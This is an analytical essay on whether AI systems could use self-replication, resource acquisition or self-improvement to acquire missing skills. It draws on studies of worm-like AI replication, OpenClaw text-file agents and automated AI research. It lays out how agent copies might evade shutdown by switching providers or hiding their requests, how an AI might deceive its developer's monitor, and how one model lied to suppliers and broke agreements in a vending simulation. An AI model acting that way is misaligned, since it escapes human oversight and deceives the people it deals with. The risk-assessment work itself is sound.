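A copy that fails most of the time can still spread if it gets enough attempts. Let p be the chance that one attempt produces a working copy, and a the average number of attempts a copy makes before it crashes or somebody switches it off. Each copy then produces, on average,

R = a × p

new copies. The population can grow only if R is above 1. With p at 81%, two attempts per copy are enough. At 33% a copy needs slightly more than three, and at 6% it needs 17.

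A small population can die out by chance even when R is above 1. If the number of new copies per copy follows a Poisson distribution with mean R (the usual pattern for counts of independent rare events), a population that starts from one copy dies out about 69% of the time when R is 1.2 and about 20% of the time when R is 2.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a test of this kind of persistence using a worm, which is software that spreads between computers on its own by copying itself. The worm was driven by a language model small enough for a single GPU, and the researchers released it into an isolated virtual network. Individual break-in attempts were prone to fail, but the copies kept trying difficult targets until an attack succeeded. They did not depend on a central machine whose failure would stop them all.

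Being bad at one skill therefore hurts replication less than it hurts most plans, which counts against premise 3 of the objection. But replication still fails if the AI lacks a skill that every route requires, however many copies try.

Outside a test network, the number of attempts an agent can make depends on how quickly defenders detect it. Palisade found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and it cites a 2024 figure from the security company Mandiant that companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. That would leave more than enough time for 17 attempts, the average needed for one copy at a 6% success rate. But the Mandiant figure covers ordinary intruders, who seldom move more than 100 gigabytes and run a GPU at full load, so an agent that did both might be detected sooner. The calculation also assumes that every attempt has a suitable target. If only one machine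 in a hundred is suitable and the agent can't tell which, it would need about 1,700 attempts per copy. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable servers is probably the main bottleneck, but they didn't test this.

Smaller models would have more devices they could copy themselves to. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic on cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole task in simplified tests. These tests left out some security steps, according to The Straits Times'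 *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and say a population of such models might take days to double. So the objection that replication needs a data centre may not hold for long. In October 2026, however, the obstacle for small models was that they had many of the component skills but couldn't reliably combine them, as the sceptic would predict.

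### Agents made of text files

An AI agent can also replicate in a much simpler way, without copying a model's weights. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post from March 2026, considers agents that run on OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model carry out long tasks on a computer. Everything that distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another fits into a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. The weights of the larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests take up about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much.

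In the post's harmless example, a woman tells her agent to copy itself and goes to bed. The agent uses her account with a hosting company to rent a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies its text files across and starts the program. In the morning there are two agents with the same personality. Neither has stolen any weights or broken into anything, and the new server doesn't need a GPU, because both agents send their requests to a language model that a company runs elsewhere.

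The author thinks current models can easily do each of these steps. RepliBench supports this view, since it found that models were already good at renting computers in 2025. This kind of replication therefore doesn't require advanced cyber skills.

Renting the servers may not require a language model. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software that, once a person starts the first instance, buys servers with bitcoin and copies itself onto them, following economic settings that each copy inherits from its parent. The researchers ran the program in a replica of the server market, so the results depend on how closely the replica matched real customers, prices and suppliers.

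Agents made of text files are easy to copy because other people supply most of what they need to run. The AI company provides the model, the hosting company provides the computer, and in the example the owner pays for both. Any of the three can withdraw that support. The post lists several ways to shut such agents down: a host can close the server, a model provider can refuse the agent's requests, and a card company can cut off its money. An agent could respond by switching to another provider, hiding what its requests are for, or using an open-weight model, though somebody would still have to run that model. The author thinks stopping these agents could be anything from simple to very difficult.

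Nobody seems to have shown that such an agent can sustain a population. As a modest first test, the post proposes checking whether an agent can keep itself running for a week on a hosting service that is hard to shut down. Its author knew of no good analysis of how reliable OpenClaw agents are over long tasks. The post compares the danger to that of computer viruses, which are expensive and annoying but don't threaten civilization. It describes the theft and spread of a powerful model's weights as a much more serious risk.

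### Simple and scaffolded reproducers

It might seem that an agent that depends on a company's model and a rented server doesn't really replicate itself. Biologists have the same problem with viruses. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith deals with it by distinguishing several kinds of reproducer, which *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* summarizes. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, can reproduce with its own machinery and isn't made of smaller things that can do so. A scaffolded reproducer relies on machinery that belongs to something else. A virus is the standard example, because it reproduces only by using the machinery of a cell. (A third kind, the collective reproducer, is made of parts that can reproduce themselves, as an animal is made of cells.)

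Godfrey-Smith presents these as idealized types with many cases in between. Mitochondria, which once lived independently and now live inside our cells, fall at different points between simple and scaffolded depending on the organism. Hintze adds that even the most independent organism needs energy, raw materials and suitable surroundings, and that people also need a mate. A replicator can therefore rely on its environment. For a keystone capability, it matters which functions the environment performs and whether it will keep performing them.

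All the AI systems in these experiments are scaffolded, since none of them can make a computer chip or generate electricity, but some depend on more outside resources than others. A model that has copied its own weights needs hardware, power and an internet connection. An OpenClaw agent also needs somebody else's language model, which makes it more like a virus.

Early computer worms needed almost no skill to replicate because they relied on the networks and computers they spread through for nearly everything. The worm that the graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released in November 1988 reached thousands of computers, a substantial part of the internet at the time, by following fixed instructions. It couldn't plan, persuade anyone or learn. A very simple program can therefore replicate and keep going for some time without its author's help, but making copies didn't bring the worm any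 closer to acquiring other skills.

An AI that wants to copy itself may find this easiest inside the company that developed it. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of a TechCrunch report, attributes this point to Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The developer already has the weights, powerful computers and software for running models in one place, so an AI there might need little skill to start an unauthorized copy. But the people best able to find the copy would also be there, and the AI would have to hide it from them or move it somewhere less convenient.

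No AI system is known to have established itself outside human control. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (9 October 2026), Sourbut says that AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and out of their own test environments, but he still classes full escape as hypothetical, though perhaps near.

### Whether copies gain skills that the original lacked

Suppose an AI system has good cyber skills but is too poor at persuasion for its final aim. Replicating by breaking into computers takes hardly any persuasion, so the system may meet all the requirements for using this keystone. The problem is the second condition, that using the keystone must raise the missing skill to the level the aim requires. A copy of the weights is exact, so it is no better at persuasion than the original.

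More copies can do more work and make more attempts. A thousand copies will help a lot in finding one gullible person among a million, but when trying to convince a particular careful official, they will all tend to fail in the same way, much as repeated runs of a model do on METR's tasks.

Living things acquire new abilities through reproduction because their offspring vary and selection favours some of them. An AI population could in principle do the same, but Hintze argues that it can't evolve if its members copy their weights perfectly. Hintze tested several ways of introducing variation. In one set of experiments, very small models copied their own weights with random changes. Some populations died out, and others improved a little and then stalled. In twelve populations, a mutation disabled the line of code that made the changes, and the models that copied themselves perfectly took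 over because none of their offspring were defective.

Hintze also tried having a model teach its successor. The parent, one of the smallest real language models available, generated text, and the child learned from it. After 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which took about two days on a rented data-centre GPU, the child had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing on standard tests. The child almost perfectly learned the instructions for making another child, but it learned much less of the parent's other knowledge, so replication reduced the model's skills in this experiment.

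A bigger budget would help, but a model must also be able to write a working program of the kind these experiments used, in which a model trains its own successor. Hintze found that five of nine leading models could do this. The smallest model of any sort that managed it had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the one Hintze could afford to copy by teaching. The models that could write the program were therefore too large for Hintze to afford to copy in this way.

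Text-file agents can vary much more easily, since the next copy inherits any edit to the files. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that agents good at surviving and spreading would become more common, within the limits of the language models they use. The agents' notes could accumulate know-how, such as which hosting companies ask few questions. But selection would favour whatever helps an agent spread. In Hintze's longer experiments, too, the parts of a program under selection adapted while the others drifted. Skill at persuasion might improve this way if the agents live on donations, but skill at AI research probably wouldn't.

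A population that relies on its surroundings can also replace the model it runs on. When an AI company releases a better model, an OpenClaw agent can start using it and immediately become more persuasive or better at planning. A population on stolen computers could likewise download a newer open-weight model, and Opus 4.6 has shown that one model can install another. Replacing the model can provide missing skills and requires no more ability than replication does. But somebody else must first develop a model with those skills and make it available, so they would have it at least as early as the population.

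Staying in operation would still give a system more time to earn money or do AI research, but it would have to start on both with the skills it already had.

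## Acquiring money, computing power and human help

An AI system's copies share its weaknesses, but the people it hires may not. A system that negotiates badly could pay a negotiator instead of learning to negotiate well. This is the main reason to think that resource acquisition might be the capability that unlocks all the others. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* pointed out that if an AI that only traded shares started an intelligence explosion, the explosion would come from labor it paid for and not from its own work.

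There are several quite different ways to get resources:

| Route | Skills it needs most | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Earning | Doing work people will pay for, finding customers | Anyone else with the same model can offer the same work |
| Trading | Forecasting prices better than other traders | It takes starting money and an account |
| Theft | Cyber skill or deception, hiding the proceeds | Victims and police look for them |
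| Persuasion | Getting people to give money, time or access | Reaching people and gaining their trust |
| Support from an owner | Being useful to the owner | The owner decides what the resources are for |

A system needs only one of these routes, so they form an OR in a fault tree, and it can choose whichever suits its strengths. An AI with excellent cyber skills but no charm could steal, and a charming one with poor cyber skills could ask for donations. The system can also try again after many failures. If one client turns down a proposal, for example, it can write to another. Resource acquisition therefore looks like the least demanding of the three candidates.

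But to turn money into the skill it wants, a system must still keep control of the money, decide what to buy and judge whether the purchase was any good. If it can't do these things, extra routes to money don't help, just as a second route didn't help much in the earlier example where both routes relied on the same weak skill. Stolen computing power is a partial exception. Palisade's agents used the machines they had broken into immediately, without buying anything.

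### Paid remote work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI can do work that people pay for. It uses 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork, had already completed, including product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and trained reviewers compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if they judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good. The average project took the professional 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, though the median price was $200.

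The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out in October 2025. In July 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%. On the leaderboard of 10 November 2026, Fable 5.2 was at 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, a Dutch news article. Some of the increase may come from better software around the models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes improvements to that software, including a second agent that criticizes the first one's work until it approves the work or the budget runs out.

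These scores make a small profit plausible. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If the jobs it did well paid the average price, a 15.8% success rate would bring in about $100 per attempt, which might not cover the cost, and a 41.3% rate would bring in about $261. Income would be much lower if the successes were mostly cheaper jobs. At the median price, a 41.3% success rate would bring in only $83 per attempt.

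An agent in this test also doesn't have to find a client, agree on a price or get paid. The test leaves out work that requires direct contact with clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and work whose results take a long time to judge (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*). Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are so self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole job. Epoch AI, which published their report, later tried six models on its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

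An AI freelancer would start with no reputation, but this may matter less than it used to. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarizes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, which followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, profiles, education, job history and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired in the kinds of work most exposed to language models, while the hourly rate became more useful. This may improve the chances of a newcomer who charges little.

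The same trend reduces what the newcomer can earn. In a September 2026 survey, 28.7% of digital freelancers said clients had asked them to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply, according to PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*. Everyone with access to a model can offer to do the jobs it can do, so competition should push the price of those jobs down towards the cost of running the model.

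### Running a business

Running a business includes much of what the Remote Labor Index leaves out, such as dealing with customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase of the company's office shop, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because of the mistakes with prices and metal cubes described earlier.

The second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, went much better. The company gave the model software for keeping track of customers and opened machines in New York and London. According to Anthropic, unprofitable weeks largely disappeared. The Decoder attributes the profits to better software and more bureaucracy, but says the shopkeeper still made legal errors and could be manipulated.

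The bureaucracy partly substituted for good judgment, since a shopkeeper who has to follow a procedure before quoting a price needs less business sense than one who doesn't. This supports the view that people can supply judgment from outside with little effort. But Anthropic's staff had watched the first shop fail, so they had a good idea of which procedures it needed. A system working alone would first have to diagnose its own failures.

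According to Willison, people also gave the model in *Project Vend* web search, a note-taking tool and a way to talk to customers on the company's own messaging system from the start. Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, has put similar machines in other companies' offices. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines and explains that its staff may help with ordering and restocking for a fee. In a small way, these agents already bought physical skills from people, though they didn't have to find those people or check that the shelves had been filled.

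Andon Labs also has a simulated version, Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending business for a year. The second edition added dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, and its main score is an average over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive test from the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same street and could email one another. Opus 5 had the highest average final balance, $11,182, or about $31 a day, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

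Opus 5 reached its balance partly by cheating. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. Dishonesty may pay less in a real market, where suppliers can sue a liar or stop selling to it, so the balance may overstate how well Opus 5 would do there.

Skill at paid work may also be separate from skill at business. Fable 5 led the Remote Labor Index in July 2026, yet it underperformed on Vending-Bench, according to Distill Intelligence, a site that collects company news. The site gives no score, so this is weak evidence. Fable 5.2 seems at least able to plan a business. It screened 22 ideas for the business that Mollick stopped before launch, which was supposed to make $20,000 a year. It chose a newsletter for equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects, and read the public agendas of 201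 local governments to write the first issues.

### Trading and theft

Trading comes closest to needing only one skill. Commenters in the online discussion of Bostrom's chapter considered an AI that learns only to place buy and sell orders. One thought it could still have catastrophic effects if it gained a very large share of the world's assets. Another replied that the world would shut the stock markets before letting a single trader become that dominant. The AI would also have to be much better than its competitors, who would presumably have AI too.

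Even if this trader succeeded, it wouldn't have a keystone capability. It would be extremely rich but unable to hire anyone, so someone else would have to spend its money.

Theft better suits AI's current strengths, since the best models are very good at finding software flaws. But the intrusion tests described earlier measured whether models could get into computers, not whether they could keep and spend stolen money. Getting caught stealing is also worse than having a freelance proposal rejected, because investigators may trace the theft back to the system.

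### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is the most impressive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The AI systems changed people's views on British policy questions more than champion debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

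In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, some with one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, and some with an AI about an unrelated subject. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The June 2026 version of the paper gives the AI's effect as nearly three times the canvassers', and the revised version gives it as more than three times. The canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the exact ratio is very uncertain, but the AI clearly did better.

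The researchers did nearly everything except hold the conversation. They recruited and paid the participants, ran the chat platform, and told the AI to use a strategy that earlier research had found effective. The charity was already well known and trusted, and the participants were giving away money they had just received. At about £12 an hour, ten minutes of a participant's time cost around £2, many times the 21 pence that the AI's persuasion added. An AI raising money for itself would have to get people's attention and earn their trust without this help.

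The sums at stake were also very small. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors over about seven years, an average of about £36.50 each. Professional canvassers may be better at raising sums of that size from strangers than at getting 36 pence in a text chat. When the researchers contacted participants again about four and a half months later, they detected no effect of either kind of conversation on a new decision to donate.

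Much of the AI's advantage in the policy experiments seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. That is still a very high level of skill, but it suggests that the advantage might shrink in a phone call or a negotiation where people don't want such long replies. Hackenburg and colleagues add that people may respond differently to persuaders they already know, and that login and verification systems may stop an AI from reaching its intended audience.

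### Support from an owner

An owner can give an AI money, computers and a bank account, so it doesn't have to earn, steal or ask for anything. All of the tests above relied on this. In the Remote Labor Index, for instance, each agent had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a data-centre GPU when it needed one.

This is probably the easiest route, because a system only has to be useful enough that somebody wants to run it. But the owner chooses the purpose and can stop paying. If the owner will buy whatever skills the system lacks, the owner is doing much of what the keystone capability was supposed to do. If the owner won't, the system has to spend the resources without permission, which again requires deception and planning.

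### From income to a usable skill

Suppose an AI system earns money by writing market reports and sets out to turn a rented warehouse into a small data centre. It needs construction drawings. Projects like this, where many files must be consistent with one another, remain among the hardest in the Remote Labor Index, so the system decides to hire someone.

An AI can fail to hire help because it doesn't realize it needs any. Particle.news' *Anthropic Concludes Project Vend After Shopkeeping AI’s Operational Failures* recounts that in the project's first phase, Claude insisted it would deliver products in person while wearing a blazer. Delivery is one of the easiest services to buy, but an AI that believes it can make deliveries itself has no reason to hire someone.

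Next, the system must receive and store its customers' money. In the first shop, Claude told customers to pay into an account it had invented, an error that a simple check would catch. Opening an account is harder. In its 2025 RepliBench tests, the AI Security Institute found that models handled cryptocurrency well but would face significant barriers in traditional finance without human helpers. A helper could open an account for the system but could then empty it, so the system needs a helper it can trust before it has bought anything.

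The system then has to choose a contractor. If it copied the client behavior described in the Upwork findings, it would give more weight to price than clients used to. That may work for a logo, but it's a worse rule for construction drawings, where a cheap contractor's mistake can be very expensive.

The system must judge the drawings when they arrive. One Remote Labor Index project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. Anyone who opened the model could see this, but a buyer who looked only at the picture would have paid. A human contractor could cheat in the same way, and the buyers who would look for a contractor are those who can't use 3D software to check the model themselves.

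Buying persuasion leads to similar difficulties. A system that hires a fundraiser doesn't need to be good at talking to donors, but it still has to decide which donors to approach and what the fundraiser may promise, and notice if the fundraiser reports calls that never happened. If it hires a programmer, it still has to describe the software it wants and check whether the result matches. Hiring people can replace charm or programming skill, but the system still needs judgment and reliability to manage them.

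### When the buyer can't check the work

The best reply to all this is that buyers usually need much less skill than makers. Most people can't build a bridge or remove an appendix, but they can cross bridges and have surgery safely by relying on licences, reviews, guarantees and courts, which are forms of environmental support. The keystone can therefore require a much lower level of a skill than the final aim does, as a useful keystone must.

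The reply is right about work that is easy to check. An AI can confirm with a camera that a machine is full without having hands, and can confirm that a company now has a registration number without legal training. Physical tasks and formalities are therefore good things for an AI to pay others to do.

It is weaker for work whose quality the buyer can't see, even after delivery. The Center for AI Safety found this when it built an automated judge to replace the human reviewers. The judge accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects and 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, while the reviewers had accepted 8.3% and 6.3%. So more than half of the Opus 4.8 work that the judge approved was not good enough. The Center says this happened because judging the work requires many of the same computer skills as doing it.

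How much this matters depends on the contractors. The judge let through at least 11% of the bad work by Opus 4.8. Suppose a buyer also accepts 11% of bad work, along with all good work. If 80% of the work on offer is good, about 3% of what it buys will be bad. If only 20% is good, about 31% will be. A poor judge can therefore do well when most contractors are honest, as most of us do when we take a car to a garage. But a buyer known to be easy to fool will attract dishonest contractors.

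Second opinions can help. If three independent experts are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Hiring three experts triples the cost, and it helps much less if they all consult the same AI model. The question also needs a clear answer, so three experts could more easily check whether a beam is strong enough than whether a five-year research plan is worth pursuing.

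A system could instead hire one very good manager to do the choosing and checking. It would then have to judge only one person rather than every piece of work. But the manager would have a lot of power over the system, and could cheat it, quit or go to the police.

If Toner is right about which AI weaknesses will last, the skills AI lacks will mostly be ones whose results are hard to check, and those are also the hardest to buy safely. Money is more likely to make up for gaps in an AI's physical abilities and legal status than for gaps in its judgment.

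### Small incomes and large resources

A system that can pay for its own server may be able to keep running without an owner, but that doesn't give it many new skills. Opus 5's simulated balance of $11,182 would pay for about 18 average projects from the Remote Labor Index, or roughly 510 hours of professional work. That could buy a set of drawings or a website, but it wouldn't pay one full-time employee for a year, let alone a team to build a better AI.

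Raising money through persuasion would also be slow. At the donation experiment's rate of an extra 21 pence per conversation, raising an extra £10,000 would take about 47,000 conversations, each with a person who had agreed to talk. Investing the money helps, but even at a return of 20% a year, which very few investors sustain, $10,000 takes about 25 years to become $1 million.

A proponent of the keystone would answer that software can be copied. A thousand agents earning $11,182 each would make about $11 million a year, enough to hire a serious team. This may be possible with enough customers, but identical agents offer identical work and would tend to undercut one another. Thousands of accounts and contracts are also harder to coordinate and conceal than one. A larger team also produces more work to check, so a system that is bad at checking would waste more money as it grew.

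An AI's developer already has the resources that could most change what the AI can do, which are the computers and staff to train its successor. The AI can get access to them without a bank account or a successful shop, but it needs to be either good enough at AI research for the developer to hand over the work or good enough at deception to take the resources unnoticed.

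## Self-improvement: what AI research takes

Access to a developer's computers gives self-improvement a big advantage over replication and resource acquisition. But AI research consists of several kinds of work, and in 2026 the best systems were much better at some than at others.

### The parts of AI research

Suppose a model negotiates badly and its developer wants the next version to do better. The work might include:

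| Part of the research | In this example |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Does the model give in too early, or does it misread what the other side wants? |
| Designing experiments | Train two copies on different practice negotiations and compare them on new ones |
| Writing code | Program the practice negotiations and the training |
| Running and repairing experiments | Find out why a training run crashed overnight |
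| Interpreting results | Work out whether the model negotiates better or has only learned to exploit the simulated opponent |
| Obtaining computing power | Get enough processors for both training runs |

The project needs all six parts, so they form an AND in a fault tree. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly describes the company's own research as a process in which a failure at any step can hold up the rest. Premise 1 of the objection, that a keystone needs several component skills, is therefore true of self-improvement.

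These six parts don't necessarily require six different skills, though. Writing code and repairing a crashed run are mostly programming, while choosing a question and interpreting a result depend on research taste. Designing an experiment takes some of each. Inside a laboratory, the developer already has the computing power, so that leaves roughly two skills, programming and research taste.

A system doing authorised research hardly needs persuasion or cyber skills, because the developer gives it an account, the files and a budget. These budgets are now large. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any time on its main internal platform, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*.

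The developer can also stop the research. In August, OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model after finding signs of dangerous cyber capabilities, and the computing power for one kind of Astra training experiment fell by 59% in a week. To do research the developer hadn't asked for, an AI would need to be able to deceive and perhaps have cyber skills. At Anthropic, for example, a monitor checks every agent action before it happens.

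Outside a lab, a system would also have to obtain computing power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a single safety research project in which Claude agents used roughly $18,000 worth of it. That is more money than Opus 5 had after its simulated year running a vending business, and the project didn't train a new leading model. By one estimate, experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. A system couldn't save much by skipping them and going straight to the final training run, because it wouldn't know what to train.

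### How much of the work AI does

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the amount of code doesn't measure its quality.

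Claude's share of the research as a whole is smaller. Anthropic rates its work on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but was not fully autonomous in any of it.

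The 80% and 26% figures are compatible because an engineer who tells Claude exactly what each file should do adds to the first but not to the second. Someone who reads "80% of the code" as "80% of the research" will greatly overestimate how close Claude is to building its successor alone.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, its agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which they succeeded. Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning. That may partly reflect what researchers asked for, since someone who enjoys planning might do it themselves and delegate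 the debugging.

All these figures come from the companies themselves, which have an interest in seeming advanced. In March, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report, provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

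Tests with a fixed goal depend less on opinion. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean that real training runs became 52 times faster. Even so, Claude is clearly superhuman at this part of the work.

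### Two papers that the experts rejected

In that test, Anthropic had already decided what to improve and how to measure it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave agents a question without a score to optimize. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent that couldn't see the paper had to answer its question and write up the findings. An author of the paper then graded the write-up like a conference submission.

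The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and processors for experiments. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering, including repairing rented machines that kept crashing. The only technical obstacle they couldn't overcome was a bug in OpenClaw, the program that ran them, which the researchers fixed. This surprised the project's collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

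Both papers were nevertheless clear failures. One got 2 out of 6 and the other got 1, the lowest possible score.

Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The agents went wrong when they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them after weak results. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other was supposed to find a way to detect when a model's data had changed. After several failed attempts, it argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

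The agents could also send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that human experts later made. But the reviewer mixed serious objections with minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, although each had spent less than half of its budget for using the model.

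Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and nearly all the same problems appeared, which makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused them. GPT-5.6 Sol did find a more realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little money left for writing.

This evidence covers only two research questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence, which they disclose as a possible bias. Developers have since released stronger models. But reviewers' preferences about methods can't explain why an agent with days left and most of its budget unspent kept polishing a paper that its own AI reviewer kept rejecting. The agents could program well enough to do AI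 research, but they had too little judgment, and their programming skill did not make up for that.

### When the goal comes with a score

Automated researchers seem to perform much better when somebody has already built a way to measure success. In the $18,000 project, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a known performance gap that a method closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

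*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a broader study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes automated researchers that tried to train ten faults out of a model while largely preserving its general abilities. The faults included deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced the faults. The improvements held up on a benchmark the automated researchers hadn't optimized for, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

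The study also recruited 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The best automated methods beat theirs. This comparison favoured the agents, because the people submitted their methods only once, while the agents could learn from repeated scores. More surprisingly, giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. If research taste means choosing a promising method, it seems to matter less when agents can try many methods and rank them on a benchmark.

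So the agents' poor judgment in the NeurIPS experiments may matter little for some kinds of AI research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much progress at leading laboratories depends on open-ended questions and how much on raising scores on known measures. Anthropic leans towards the second, arguing that ideas that change the field come years apart and that in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it.

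### Whether research taste is a separate bottleneck

Anthropic says people still have the advantage in research taste, which includes knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. But it allows that AI systems might eventually acquire taste too, as they did the ability to explain jokes.

It has tried to measure one part of this. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

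Anthropic had chosen moments when the person did badly. On 127 other moments, when the person's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If we apply both rates to Mythos Preview, it would make the better choice more than half the time only if people were going wrong in more than about two thirds of their decisions:

0.64w + 0.20(1 − w) > 0.5, so w > 0.68

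where w is the share of decisions that go wrong. Skilled researchers presumably do better than that. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that taste is improving along with other skills, but 129 cases leave each percentage uncertain by about eight points either way, and a Claude model was the judge.

Research taste may itself be several skills. The agents in the NeurIPS experiments were good at suggesting hypotheses and bad at deciding when to abandon one. More reasoning before each step greatly improved their writing and literature reviews, but the agents kept making the same kinds of bad decisions. The study's collaborators disagree about whether to call the problem poor judgment, a lack of creativity or getting locked into an early belief. In November, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, and the ability missing there may have been a different one.

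A system could try to make up for poor research taste by running more experiments. If one in four of a good researcher's ideas works and one in twenty of the system's does, the system needs five times as many experiments for each success. That may be worthwhile when each experiment takes little time and compute and the results can be scored reliably, but not when each one takes a week on thousands of processors. It is even less worthwhile if the system can't tell which of the twenty ideas worked.

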